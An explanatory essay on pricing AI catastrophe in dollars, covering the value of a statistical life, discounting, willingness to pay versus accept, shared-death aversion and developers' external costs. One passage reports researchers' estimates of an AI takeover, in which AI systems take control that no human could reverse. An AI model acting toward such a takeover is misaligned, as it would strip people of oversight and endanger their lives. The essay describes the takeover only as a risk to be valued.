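# Putting a dollar value on AI catastrophe: statistical lives, willingness to pay and future generations

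## What a dollar figure for AI catastrophe measures

A dollar figure for AI catastrophe is an estimate of the harm people would suffer if artificial intelligence killed much or all of humanity, weighted by the chance of that happening. Economists build such figures with cost-benefit analysis, which governments use to decide whether a road barrier or a limit on arsenic in drinking water is worth having. The analyst lists a measure's benefits and costs, converts both into dollars, and recommends the measure if the benefits are larger.

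The dollar figure counts each death at a standard price. US federal agencies generally use $10 million for each death avoided, as Gilson (2026) notes in an article on the work of the Stanford economist Charles Jones. Economists call this price the value of a statistical life. They infer it from what people will pay for small cuts in their own risk of dying, so it does not imply that anyone would sell their life for that amount.

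### The basic product

In its simplest form the calculation is a multiplication with one term added on:

value of a change in risk = change in probability × number of deaths × value per death + an allowance for future people

The United States has about 340 million people. Without counting future people, their deaths at $10 million each come to $3,400 trillion. A 1% chance of losing them all comes to $34 trillion, which is more than the US economy produces in a year (about $31 trillion). In Gilson's account, Jones does the calculation for one person, multiplying $10 million by a 1% chance of death to get $100,000, compared with US income per head of around $86,000.

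Every factor in the product involves a decision. The analyst can count deaths only in the US or among all 8.2 billion people alive, 24 times as many. The price of $10 million per death comes from choices people make about small risks, and it is far from clear that it applies when the risk is large and everyone shares it. At that price, the deaths of everyone in the US would come to $3.4 quadrillion, which is about a hundred years of American output and more than anyone could pay. The allowance for future people can be zero, if the analyst counts only those now living, or far larger than everything else in the formula.

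The formula uses the *change* in the probability of catastrophe, while public debate is mostly about its level. On this arithmetic, a safety programme that lowers the risk from 10% to 9.9% is worth $3.4 trillion, and so is one that lowers it from 1% to 0.9%. The level affects a programme's value only if a higher risk is also easier to reduce, which may well be true but is a further assumption.

### Why a developer's own accounts omit most of the harm

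A company deciding whether to train a more powerful model also weighs gains against costs, but it counts only its own. An external cost is harm that an activity does to people who are not party to it and that its price leaves out. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) gives a small example, in which electric utilities build capacity for the data centres they expect. If the data centres use less power than forecast, the utilities may recover the money from other customers if regulators approve, and households can end up paying more for the same electricity.

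The textbook remedy is a corrective tax, also called a Pigouvian tax after the English economist Arthur Pigou. The government sets the tax equal to the external cost of one more unit of the activity. The firm then faces the full cost and cuts back wherever the activity is worth less to it than the harm to others. Faivre and Cen examine catastrophic risk as a possible external cost of AI, alongside power bills and lost jobs.

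An AI developer's shareholders would bear only a small fraction of the loss from a catastrophe. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, ended its first day on the stock market in November 2026 with a value of roughly $1.75 trillion, according to ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). Its shareholders cannot lose more than their shares are worth, which is about 0.05% of the $3.4 quadrillion loss to the American public from extinction. A 1% risk of extinction is therefore an expected loss of $17.5 billion to shareholders on their shares and $34 trillion to the American public.

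The company's shareholders and employees would presumably want to avoid a catastrophe that killed them along with everybody else, but their share of the loss would be small because there are few of them. If they numbered 100,000, their lives would add $1 trillion at the standard price, and they would still bear less than a tenth of one percent of the total loss.

Insurance does not close the gap. Anthropic warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" in the prospectus for its share sale, and said that the insurance industry as a whole might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*).

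Competition weakens the incentive that remains. Jones regards the AI companies as caught in a prisoner's dilemma, where each party's best choice for itself leaves all of them worse off. Each company races because it expects the others to carry on even if it slows down, so that its restraint would add little safety, and because it may believe itself more careful than its rivals. Anthropic's prospectus fits this description fairly well. In it, the company conceded that its models' abilities may advance faster than its safety measures, as Mills (2026) notes in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz concludes from the same document, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), that Anthropic will pace its development only if the rest of the industry does too.

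In *The Big Whine* (2026), the economist Dean Baker argues that the likelier AI disasters fall well short of extinction, such as a system destroying a bank's records or seizing a city's traffic lights. Lawsuits would bankrupt the company responsible, and its executives might face prosecution, so developers have a strong private reason to prevent accidents of that size. Baker suspects that their talk of catastrophe is partly a bid for government protection from liability. He is right about bankruptcy, but a company can't lose more than it is worth. A company worth $1.75 trillion loses the same amount in a $2 trillion disaster as in one a thousand times worse, so its incentive to take care stops growing once the harm exceeds its value.

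### Three questions that need different figures

The first use of a dollar figure is to decide how much to spend on mitigation, meaning any spending or restraint that lowers the probability of catastrophe. Only the size of that reduction matters here. Using the American figure above, a $100 billion programme breaks even if it lowers the probability of extinction by about one part in 34,000. The best budget is the one at which the last dollar spent prevents exactly one dollar of expected harm. An economist can calculate this without judging whether AI is good overall.

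To judge whether to build the technology at all, an analyst must weigh all the risk that AI adds against all its benefits, which may include new medicines and longer lives as well as higher incomes. The answer also depends on who is choosing. If one country abstains while others go ahead, it gives up the benefits but removes only part of the risk, so the probability of catastrophe falls by less than the headline figure.

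A tax or liability rule requires a narrower figure, the part of the harm from one more unit of activity that the developer does not already bear. Estimating it means dividing the total risk among chips, training runs or companies. Faivre and Cen distinguish between taxing AI to correct behaviour, to redistribute gains and losses, and to fund oversight, and the right rate depends on which of these the legislature wants. Jones, for example, has floated a tax on GPUs, the chips that run AI models, to pay for safety research. A government could set that tax at whatever the research costs, which might be much less than the external cost of the chips. Courts impose liability after the harm, so it can deter a developer only if the developer could pay and someone would survive to sue.

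A technology may be well worth having and still warrant far more safety spending than it gets, so a large mitigation budget is not evidence that anyone should stop building it.

### Discounting and diminishing marginal utility

Discounting converts a future benefit into its value today. At a discount rate (r) of 3% a year, $100 next year is worth about $97 now, and $1 million a century from now is worth about $52,000. At 1%, the million is worth about $370,000. Small differences in the rate make large differences in value over long periods, which are part of what arguments about extinction concern.

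There are two reasons to discount the future. Some people hold that welfare counts for less merely because it comes later, which economists call pure time preference (ρ). The other reason is economic growth, because an extra dollar will do people in 2100 less good if they are richer than people today.

That second reason rests on diminishing marginal utility, the idea that each further dollar adds less to a person's well-being than the one before. A hundred dollars matters more to a cleaner than to a banker. Economists describe how fast the value of extra consumption falls with a number called relative risk aversion (θ). If θ is 1, a person who consumes twice as much gets half the benefit from an extra dollar; if θ is 2, a quarter. The standard formula puts the two reasons together:

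r = ρ + θ × g

where g is the yearly growth of consumption per person. With ρ at 1%, θ at 2 and growth at 1.5%, the discount rate is 4%.

The growth part of the formula is about dollars, and it gives no reason to think a death in 2100 is less bad than a death now, since a richer person does not have less to live for. An analyst who applies the full discount rate to future deaths while holding the price per death at $10 million in effect treats richer people's lives as mattering less. Pure time preference does discount future lives directly, which is why philosophers and economists disagree about it.

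Diminishing marginal utility also affects catastrophe figures in the present. A family can give up $100 and hardly notice, but giving up half its income is much worse than adding up the harm of many separate $100 losses would suggest. So the amount people would pay to escape a large risk need not be a simple multiple of what they would pay to escape a small one. Diminishing marginal utility also limits the benefits of greater wealth. Ten times the income brings much less than ten times the well-being, whereas death takes away all of it. A higher θ therefore weakens the case for risking lives to gain wealth.

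### The probabilities in circulation

Economics does not supply the probability of catastrophe. Economists take it from AI researchers, and the researchers disagree by a wide margin.

For a time, the usual source for the probability of AI catastrophe was a survey of 2,778 AI researchers published in 2024. The median respondent put the chance of human extinction, or a similarly severe loss of human power, at 5%. A question that referred to losing control of AI had a median answer of 10%. A minority gave very high numbers, which raised the mean on the first question to 14.4%, according to *The Case FOR AI Existential Risk*. Using that mean instead of the median raises the American figure from $170 trillion to about $490 trillion, if one treats the whole probability as extinction. The researchers answered before the advances of 2025 and 2026, and their survey is now mostly of historical interest.

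In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (research on making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend) at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reports that he was backing a colleague, Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned in protest. The estimate concerns future systems that might improve themselves; Hubinger called the risk from existing models "low", according to ZMINA's *Anthropic researcher puts risk of AI wiping out humanity at over 10%* (2026). Similar estimates had appeared well before Hubinger's post, which some readers took for marketing ahead of Anthropic's share sale. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) cites Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who has put the chance of extinction at 10% to 20%, and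 Elon Musk, who has gone as high as 20%.

Paul Christiano, who helped invent the standard method of training models on people's ratings of their answers and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, went further in November. In a lecture in Toronto, he spoke of a "high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" (Field 2026, *'Sock puppets'*). He put the chance at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible (Wells 2026, *Driverless*). On a podcast a few days after the lecture, speaking as a private citizen, he described the danger as "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk over the next year" (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*).

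Christiano estimates the chance of an AI takeover, meaning a world in which AI systems are in control and no human could stop them, rather than the chance of extinction. Christiano thinks many people would quite likely die in a takeover, but perhaps not all, so an economist must multiply the estimate by the share of people who would die before using it in the formula. If that share were half on average, a 10% chance of takeover would count as a 5% risk of death for each person. The total would still leave out the survivors' loss of control over their own affairs, since the formula puts a price only on deaths.

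Others think the danger is remote or imaginary. Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, has "zero concerns" about human extinction (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus dismisses extinction by 2030 as fantasy but insists that AI already does harm and carries many real risks. Baker grants that AI could conceivably end humanity but thinks a nuclear war is far more likely, and admits to very limited expertise in AI.

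These estimates are judgments, because there is no record of past cases like the one insurers have for house fires. They also cover different events over different periods. Hubinger's 10% over a decade is roughly 1% a year, a tenth of Christiano's estimate for takeover in the next year.

The dollar figure is proportional to the probability of extinction. Counting only American lives, a 5% risk comes to $170 trillion and a 10% risk to $340 trillion. If LeCun's remark means a probability of zero, the figure is zero. An economist can also average these estimates instead of choosing one. Someone who sees a 90% chance that there is no risk and a 10% chance that the risk is 10% has an overall probability of 1%, which again gives $34 trillion.

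## The value of a statistical life

The dollar figure is as sensitive to the price put on a death as to the probability of catastrophe, but economists know much more about the price. They have estimated it for about five decades from people's behaviour and survey answers.

The value of a statistical life (VSL) is the amount a group will pay for small cuts in its members' risk of death, divided by the expected number of deaths avoided. Suppose a safety measure would lower the risk of dying this year by 1 in 10,000 for each of 10,000 people, and each of them would pay up to $1,000 for it. Together they would pay $10 million, and on average one fewer of them would die, so the VSL is $10 million. Dividing one person's payment by the reduction in that person's risk ($1,000 ÷ 0.0001) gives the same number.

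The life is "statistical" because nobody knows in advance whose death the measure will prevent. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's guide *Mortality Risk Valuation*, the VSL is not what anyone would pay to prevent the certain death of a particular person. Someone facing certain death might hand over everything they own, and a mining company may spend without limit to reach one trapped miner. The VSL does not measure lost earnings either. A worker on $60,000 a year with 25 years left before retirement will earn $1.5 million, and a pensioner will earn nothing, yet both will pay to avoid dying. It is also not a judgment of moral worth, since a rich person will usually pay more than a poor one for the same cut in risk because they have more money.

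The term "value of a statistical life" causes enough confusion that the EPA has proposed replacing it with "value of mortality risk", measured in dollars per one-in-a-million chance of dying. A value of $10 million per statistical life is $10 in those units.

### The rate of exchange between money and survival

The American economist Thomas Schelling argued in 1968 that governments should value safety by what the people at risk would pay for it. Michael Jones-Lee, a British economist, put the idea into mathematical form in the 1970s, and Sherwin Rosen of the University of Chicago extended it in 1988 to gains in life expectancy.

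The basic model describes a person with wealth w who will die during the coming year with probability p. If the person lives, the wealth gives utility u(w). If the person dies, it goes to heirs, and v(w) is the utility the person attaches to leaving it. Expected utility is then

(1 − p) × u(w) + p × v(w)

A small rise in p costs the person u(w) − v(w) for each unit of added risk. A small rise in wealth brings (1 − p) × u′(w) + p × v′(w) for each extra dollar, where u′ and v′ are the utility of one more dollar in life and at death. The person is willing to trade one for the other at the rate where the loss and the gain cancel:

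VSL = [u(w) − v(w)] ÷ [(1 − p) × u′(w) + p × v′(w)]

The numerator is how much better it is to be alive than dead, in units of utility. The denominator is the expected utility of an extra dollar, so dividing by it converts utility into money. If being alive is worth 100 units more than being dead, and an extra dollar adds 0.00001 units, the VSL is $10 million. Cutting the risk of death by 1 in 10,000 is then worth 0.01 units to this person, or $1,000, as in the example above.

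Economists call such an exchange rate a marginal rate of substitution, and *Mortality Risk Valuation in Policy Assessment*, the OECD's 2025 review of the field, defines the value of a statistical life this way. "Marginal" means that the rate holds only for small changes.

Richer people have a higher VSL in this model for two reasons. They have more to enjoy if they live, which raises the numerator, and they will miss a dollar less, which lowers the denominator. If money is more useful to the living than to the dead, VSL also rises with the level of risk, because someone who will probably die anyway gives up little by spending and so will pay more for the same cut in risk. This effect is negligible at the risks most people run in a year.

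### Wages and surveys

Most American evidence comes from wages. If two jobs are alike except that one kills an extra 1 in 10,000 workers a year and pays $1,000 a year more, the workers who take it are accepting $10 million per expected death. No two jobs match this closely, so economists collect data on thousands of workers and estimate how pay varies with the death rate in their industry and occupation, after allowing for education, experience and other influences on pay. Other economists study what people spend on smoke detectors, bicycle helmets or safer cars.

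Strictly, a wage premium measures willingness to accept, the least people would take as compensation for a risk, while spending on a helmet measures willingness to pay. In theory, the two should be nearly equal for a small risk, because gaining or losing $1,000 hardly changes the worker's wealth.

The wage premium for danger is small and hard to isolate. American workers die on the job at a rate of about 3.5 per 100,000 a year, which at a VSL of $10 million should add roughly $350 to an average worker's annual pay. Other influences on pay that are correlated with danger can easily obscure an amount that small. Dangerous jobs are often dirty and exhausting as well, and an economist who attributes all the extra pay to danger will estimate too high a VSL. Highly skilled workers tend to give up some potential pay for safer jobs, so the estimate will be too low if the data don't fully account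 for skill. The method also assumes that workers know the risks, and it relies on data from people who took dangerous jobs, who may mind danger less than others do. Researchers may also be slower to publish results showing that dangerous jobs pay less, which raises the average published estimate.

Surveys avoid these problems by asking people what they would pay for a stated cut in risk. They can cover retired people and any cause of death, but respondents don't actually have to pay, and many struggle to grasp tiny probabilities. Respondents often offer about the same sum for a cut of 2 in 10,000 as for 1 in 10,000. If that sum is $500, the VSL is $2.5 million when the survey asks about the larger cut and $5 million when it asks about the smaller one, so the estimate depends partly on which question the researcher chooses.

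Estimates of the value of a statistical life vary widely. The OECD pooled more than 4,000 of them from 277 studies in 49 countries and still found no clear consensus on how best to summarise them for policy. The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) commissioned its own review of the better studies and derived from it a low value of $6.6 million for 2026, a central value of $14.1 million and a high value of $21.5 million (Kearsley 2026, *HHS Standard Values for Regulatory Analysis, 2026*). At these values, a 1% risk of death for everyone in the United States comes to $22 trillion, $48 trillion or $73 trillion. This threefold range is small compared with the disagreement over the probability of catastrophe.

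### Official values in 2026

Current U.S. values are well above the $10 million that most work on AI risk uses. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) sets the VSL at $14.2 million in 2025 prices, a figure in effect since March 2026 and almost the same as HHS's central value. The department began with $2.5 million in 1993, according to its *Treatment of the Economic Value of a Statistical Life in Departmental Analyses* (2008). Inflation alone would have raised that to less than $6 million by now. The rest of the increase comes from newer research and growth in incomes.

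The EPA recommends valuing a statistical life at $7.4 million in 2006 dollars, updated to the year of the analysis. The Daily Beast reports that the agency uses a figure of roughly $11.7 million.

In January 2026, however, the EPA stopped putting a dollar value on the health benefits of cutting ozone and fine particles. Cutting these two pollutants accounts for most of the lives that its air rules save. In its economic analysis of a rule on gas-fired turbines, the EPA (2026) argued that its past estimates had given the public "a false sense of precision", since they depended on uncertain links between emissions, exposure and death, and often on a single national average for the benefit of each ton removed. It promised to keep counting the tons until it was confident enough in its models to put a dollar value on the effects. The analysis gives the rule's costs and savings in dollars. An EPA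 spokeswoman told reporters that not monetising an effect does not mean ignoring it, according to The New York Times' *E.P.A. to Stop Considering Lives Saved by Limiting Air Pollution* (2026).

Economists who work on these methods were not persuaded. W. Kip Viscusi of Vanderbilt University, who helped develop the government's system for pricing health risks, told Newsday that using a zero value for expected lives saved was "unprecedented". Hubbell and Krupnick (2026), in *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits*, point out that the costs of regulation are also uncertain. The agency discusses that uncertainty in six lines of its analysis and reports the costs anyway. For decades, expert panels have consistently judged that fine particles cause early death.

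Hubbell and Krupnick have the stronger argument. A comparison made in dollars leaves out any benefit with no dollar value, whatever the agency intends, and the usual remedy for uncertainty is to give a range. The dispute also matters for AI, because an agency that held to the EPA's standard would put no dollar value on AI catastrophe. The EPA's objection concerns the number of deaths more than the dollar value of each one, and the number of deaths from AI is far less certain than the number from soot.

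Other governments use lower values. The OECD notes that official values in the United States and Canada exceed European ones even after adjustment for income. Part of the gap is probably due to method, since European governments have relied mainly on surveys, while the United States has historically used wage data. Norway and Denmark ran national surveys to set their values. Britain's transport ministry uses a "value of a prevented fatality" of roughly £2 million, less than a quarter of the American figure, so a British analyst who used it would report a proportionally smaller loss from the same catastrophe.

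Official values can also lag far behind research. Canada's guidelines still recommended C$8 million in 2024, when a new review of the evidence supported C$13 million. New Zealand's transport agency raised its value from NZ$5 million to NZ$12.5 million in a single update, which put it far above the values used by other New Zealand agencies.

### 180 years of consumption

Economists often express the VSL as a multiple of yearly consumption, to compare it with what people could pay. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) divides $10 million by US consumption per person in 2023, about $56,000, and finds that an average American's remaining life is worth around 180 years of consumption. Avoiding a 1 in 10,000 risk of death is then worth 1.8% of a year's consumption, the same $1,000 as before.

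A typical 40-year-old has about 40 years left, so the ratio of the VSL to annual consumption implies that each remaining year is worth four and a half times what the person will consume in it. The reason is diminishing marginal utility. To buy a little safety, a person would give up their last dollar of spending, which adds the least to their well-being. The VSL measures the well-being of the whole year in units of that dollar.

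The ratio depends on the VSL used to calculate it. With the Department of Transportation's 2023 value of $13.2 million, it would be about 236. Jones allows for this by testing ratios from 90 to 270.

### Income

The income elasticity of the VSL is the percentage by which the VSL rises when income rises by 1%. HHS assumes an elasticity of 1 and expects real earnings to grow by about 1.1% a year, so its central value rises from $14.1 million in 2026 to $15.6 million in 2035. Norway's finance ministry also implicitly assumes an elasticity of 1. When the elasticity is 1 and consumption grows at the same rate as income, the ratio of the VSL to consumption stays constant as incomes rise.

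The model above points to a larger response. If relative risk aversion (θ) is 2, a common choice and the one Jones makes, doubling a person's wealth cuts the utility of an extra dollar to a quarter. The denominator of the VSL formula therefore falls to a quarter of its previous value while the numerator does not shrink, so the VSL at least quadruples. This implies an elasticity of 2 or more, which conflicts with HHS's assumption. The OECD lists how to adjust for income, both over time and between countries, among the unsettled research questions.

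The choice of income elasticity makes little difference over a few years of ordinary growth, but it matters a good deal if AI makes people much richer before any catastrophe. If incomes doubled, a $10 million VSL would become $20 million with an elasticity of 1 and $40 million with an elasticity of 2. Jones concluded in earlier work that as people get richer, life becomes more valuable relative to goods, and slowing or even stopping a dangerous technology may become the best choice.

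### Dread

People may also pay more to avoid some ways of dying than others. The EPA concluded in a 2010 review that the evidence justified a higher value for cancer, partly because the illness is long and partly because people dread it, but its guidance still recommends a single central figure. Britain's Health and Safety Executive, which regulates workplace risks, has used double the normal value for cancer deaths. A premium of that size for deaths caused by AI would double the catastrophe figure, but the premium would be a guess until someone measured it.

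### Age, life-years and health care

A standard VSL assigns the same value to the death of a child and the death of a 90-year-old. The main alternative is to value years of life instead of lives. HHS calculates the value of a life-year by spreading its VSL of $14.1 million over the remaining life expectancy of a 40-year-old, about the average age in the studies behind that VSL. A 40-year-old can expect to live 40.7 more years. HHS discounts the later years at 3% a year, which reduces the total to 23.1, and divides $14.1 million by 23.1 to get $611,000 per life-year.

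HHS does the same with quality-adjusted life-years (QALYs), which count a year in poor health as less than a full year. A 40-year-old has fewer of these left than calendar years, so each one is worth more:

| Discount rate | Life-years left at 40 | Value of a life-year | QALYs left at 40 | Value of a QALY |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40.7 | $346,000 | 33.6 | $420,000 |
| 3% | 23.1 | $611,000 | 19.5 | $726,000 |
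| 7% | 13.7 | $1,030,000 | 11.7 | $1,205,000 |

The values at 0% are the central VSL divided by the undiscounted years. A higher discount rate raises the value of a life-year, the reverse of its usual effect, because the same VSL is divided by fewer discounted years. The rates come from Circular A-4, the White House's instructions for cost-benefit analysis. The 2023 edition had moved to a rate of 2%, but Kenkel notes that the Trump administration rescinded it and reinstated the 2003 edition, which uses rates of 3% and 7%.

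Viscusi has also estimated the value of a life-year directly from wages instead of deriving it from a VSL. He reports $600,000 to $800,000 at a 3% discount rate, and more than double that at 10%, in an abstract quoted in Solum's *Viscusi on The Value of a Statistical Life Year* (2026). HHS's figure is at the bottom of his range.

Pricing by life-years lowers the value of saving old people. Someone with ten discounted years left would count for $6.1 million, less than half of HHS's VSL. The EPA tried a lower value for people over 65 in 2003, and the outcry over this "senior discount" has kept agencies away from the idea. In 2024 the Consumer Product Safety Commission, which regulates household goods, adopted a VSL for children of twice the adult value, about $26 million. It withdrew the guidance in February 2026 and went back to one value for all ages. In its notice in the Federal Register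 (2026), the commission objected that the evidence came from a handful of surveys, some of them of parents in Milan and Orlando, and that the value of protecting a person would halve on their 18th birthday.

For an event that killed everyone, these adjustments would largely cancel out. Children would count for more and older people for less, and the average American is close in age to the 40-year-old HHS uses in its calculations. Age would matter more in a catastrophe that spared some age groups, as a pandemic might.

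Health services use much lower prices. For about two decades NICE, which decides what treatments England's National Health Service should fund, generally approved those that cost less than £20,000 to £30,000 per QALY. In late 2025 the British government agreed to raise the range to £25,000 to £35,000. Even the new upper limit is less than a tenth of HHS's $726,000. At that limit, preventing the death of a 40-year-old with 19.5 discounted QALYs left is worth under $1 million.

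Using that price would shrink the catastrophe figure by more than nine-tenths, but NICE's threshold is designed for a fixed health budget. Money for a new drug comes out of other patients' care, and the threshold is meant to reflect roughly how much health that money would have bought them. The VSL measures how much of their own spending people would give up to be safer. A safety programme funded by general taxation reduces that private spending, so the VSL is the better guide to its value. If the money came out of the health budget instead, the analyst would also have to count the patients who went without treatment.

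## Adding up deaths when everyone could die at once

At the American price of $10 million each, the deaths of all 8.2 billion people now alive come to $82 quadrillion. In *Existential AI risk*, a comment on Jones's work, the economist Judith Chevalier (2025) points out that economists who use this sum must assume that losing everybody costs the same as losing each person separately. That is true only if people would pay to avoid a large risk at the same rate as a small one, deaths count the same whether they come together or one at a time, and extinction destroys nothing of value beyond the lives of the people it kills.

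### The price of a large risk

We can check the price using only Jones's figures, a θ of 2 and a remaining life worth 180 years of consumption. Suppose a person can give up a share w of one year's consumption to remove a probability p of dying at the end of that year.

When θ is 2, the utility of consuming c is a constant minus 1/c, where c = 1 stands for the person's normal consumption. Cutting consumption to 1 − w therefore costs 1/(1 − w) − 1 units of utility, which simplifies to w/(1 − w). One unit is what a year's consumption would be worth if every dollar of it mattered as little as the last one. The person's remaining life is worth 180 of these units, so removing the risk is worth 180p. The most the person will pay is the share at which cost and benefit are equal:

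w/(1 − w) = 180 × p

The linear rule, which simply multiplies the risk by the VSL, gives w = 180p. For someone who consumes $56,000 a year, the two compare as follows:

| Risk removed | Linear rule, share of a year's consumption | Most the person would pay | In dollars | Dollars per expected death |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1.8% | 1.8% | $990 | $9.9 million |
| 0.1% | 18% | 15% | $8,500 | $8.5 million |
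| 1% | 180% | 64% | $36,000 | $3.6 million |
| 10% | 1,800% | 95% | $53,000 | $0.53 million |

At a risk of 1 in 10,000, the two methods agree almost exactly. At 1%, the linear rule implies that someone who consumes $56,000 a year would pay about $100,000, and at 10% it implies they would pay 18 years' consumption in a single year. In utility, a 10% risk is exactly ten times as bad for them as a 1% risk, as the linear rule implies. But they would not pay ten times as much to avoid it, because each dollar they give up is more useful to them than the one before, and they can't pay more than they have.

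For all Americans together, removing a 10% risk of extinction is worth $340 trillion by the linear rule and $18 trillion by this method. The linear rule is still right for small reductions in risk. A programme that lowers the risk from 10% to 9.99% removes 1 in 10,000, so the top row of the table applies. But a government cannot buy a thousand such reductions at the same price, because each purchase leaves people poorer and lowers the amount they would pay for the next.

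Confining the payment to one year makes the result more extreme. One person facing a 1% risk could borrow, or sell a house, and spread the cost over decades. A whole society would have more trouble doing this, because when everyone wants to pay at once there is nobody left to borrow from. It could cut investment and let its buildings and machines run down, but there is a limit to how much it could raise that way.

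### Being paid to bear the risk

A developer that wants to expose people to a risk might offer to compensate them. The amount people would accept to bear a risk (willingness to accept) is close to the amount they would pay to avoid it (willingness to pay) only while the risk is small.

If the person's consumption rises by a share x for one year, their utility rises by 1 − 1/(1 + x). This can never exceed one unit, because with θ at 2 extra consumption loses its value very quickly. Bearing a risk of p lowers their expected utility by 180p units. To accept a risk of 0.1%, the person would need 22% more consumption, compared with the 15% they would pay to remove it. To accept a risk of 0.5%, they would need an extra nine times their normal consumption, about $500,000, though they would pay only $26,500 to remove it. Once the risk passes 1 in 180, or about 0.56%, the loss is more than one unit,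 so no amount of extra consumption that year would make up for it and willingness to accept has no finite value.

The threshold depends on θ and on limiting compensation to one year. Spreading the compensation over more years would raise it. If θ is 1, utility rises without limit as consumption grows, so some finite sum always suffices. For a 1% risk, that sum is about five times a year's consumption. For a 10% risk, it is about 66 million times a year's consumption, which nobody could pay either.

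An analyst therefore finds that Americans would pay $18 trillion to remove a 10% risk of extinction but would accept no sum to bear it. Which measure to use is partly a legal and moral question. If people have a right not to be exposed to the risk, the developer should have to buy their consent, and willingness to accept is the proper measure. Most cost-benefit analysis uses willingness to pay, which assumes that the public must pay for its own safety.

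### Shared and independent deaths

Suppose a technology gives each of 10,000 people a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying. If their risks are independent, on average one of them will die, and the chance that they all die is practically zero. If they share a single risk, there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that all of them die, and otherwise nobody does. The expected number of deaths is one in both cases. Standard cost-benefit analysis values both cases equally and is in that sense "catastrophe neutral", as Rheinberger and Treich (2016) explain in their research review, *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe*.

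A good argument for neutrality is that each person's own chance of dying is the same either way, so people who care only about their own survival would pay the same to remove either risk. A government that counted shared deaths double would sometimes act against everyone's interests. For example, it would choose an independent risk of 1.9 in 10,000 over a shared risk of 1 in 10,000, which would make everyone nearly twice as likely to die.

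Aversion to shared deaths also conflicts with fairness, as Keeney (1980) proved in *Equity and Public Risk*. Suppose one person has a 20% risk of death and another has none. Giving each an independent 10% risk looks fairer and leaves the expected number of deaths unchanged, but it creates a 1% chance that both die. Keeney's proof assumes that people's risks are independent, but extinction would kill everyone together, which is already as equal as a disaster can be.

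In surveys, most people do not consider deaths in a single accident worse than the same number in separate accidents, and many prefer the single accident. Rheinberger and Treich list 19 survey results, of which 13 show a preference for the more catastrophic option, three show aversion to it and three are mixed. When researchers asked 222 people about the London Underground, 67% thought 25 to 30 deaths in separate accidents were worse than the same number in one accident, and 20% thought the opposite. But respondents in a study of power generation gave extra weight to the size of a nuclear accident.

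The wording and setting of the question can reverse people's answers. Hammerton and colleagues (1982), in *Equity and Public Risk: Some Empirical Results*, asked people to choose between the certain death of one unidentified person in a group of 100 and an independent 1-in-100 risk of death for each member, which might kill several. Of 118 people, 100 chose the certain death. When other researchers later repeated the question, 42 of 53 people chose the independent risks.

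These surveys are weak evidence about extinction, partly because most involve fewer than 1,000 deaths. People tend to react less to each additional death as the total grows, so a respondent who treats 1,000 deaths as less than ten times as bad as 100 may simply be failing to imagine the larger number.

The economist Thomas Schelling gave a reason to prefer shared deaths that does not depend on such failures. In his example, a family of four must fly, and one of the four available aircraft is defective, but nobody knows which. Schelling would have the family fly together. Each member is as likely to survive as if they had split up, but there is almost no chance that some will be left to mourn the others.

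The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues, by contrast, that the deaths of 200 million Americans would be far more than a million times as bad as the deaths of 200. This is plausible, since a country that lost two-thirds of its people would probably also lose its hospitals, food supply and government, and the survivors would suffer. But extinction would leave no survivors to grieve or suffer. Sunstein's argument is therefore strongest for a catastrophe that kills most people but not everyone, and extinction can be worse than the sum of its deaths only if it destroys something besides those lives.

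Evolution may explain why shared risks feel worse than independent ones. Suppose each member of a family line has either one or three surviving children, with equal odds. If each person's luck is independent, the average is two, and one ancestor has about 1,024 descendants after ten generations. If everyone in a generation shares the same luck, the typical result is five good generations and five bad ones, which leaves only 243 descendants. If a bad generation means no children at all, the first one ends the line. The economist Arthur Robson showed in 1996 that natural selection can therefore favour greater aversion to shared risk than to independent risk.

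Later work has narrowed that result. Robson and Samuelson (2019), in *Evolved attitudes to idiosyncratic and aggregate risk in age-structured populations*, found that the effect depends on the kind of risk and on age, and that shared risk to the fertility of the young can even speed up population growth. Robatto and Szentes (2017), in *On the biological foundation of risk preferences*, treat sudden falls in population separately from changes in birth and death rates, and extinction belongs with the sudden falls. Explaining where a preference came from also does not settle whether a government should spend money to satisfy it.

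### What else extinction would destroy

The VSL comes from people who expect the world to go on without them and their wealth to pass to heirs. The VSL formula subtracts the utility of leaving that inheritance, v(w), from the loss. Extinction leaves no heirs, so v(w) falls to zero and the loss grows. If being alive is worth 110 units of utility and leaving an inheritance is worth 10, an ordinary death is a loss of 100 units, or $10 million in the earlier example, while a death in an extinction is a loss of 110 units, or $11 million.

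Other adjustments lower the total. Some parents pay for their own safety mainly because their children would suffer if they died, and that motive disappears if the children die too. Parents would also pay a great deal to keep their children alive, but the sum already includes a VSL for each child, so adding the parents' concern may count the same death twice.

The largest omission from a sum of VSLs is everything that would have happened after the people now alive had died. In *The economics of human extinction* (2026), a lecture published by the Australian Treasury, the economist and politician Andrew Leigh models social welfare as a stream of utility over time, multiplied by a survival term that is 1 while humanity exists and 0 afterwards. Consumption recovers after a depression or a war, but the survival term stays at zero after extinction. A sum of VSLs covers only the part of the stream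 that people alive today would have enjoyed, and the value of the later generations it leaves out is a separate ethical question. The sum also leaves out what living people would pay for their languages, religions and unfinished work to outlast them, which no one has measured.

### What the United States pays to stop asteroids

Chevalier compares the summed value of lives with what a government has spent to prevent a disaster that could kill everyone. She uses asteroids as her example because a large one could cause extinction, a smaller one could destroy a city, and a country that deflects one can't keep the benefits to itself.

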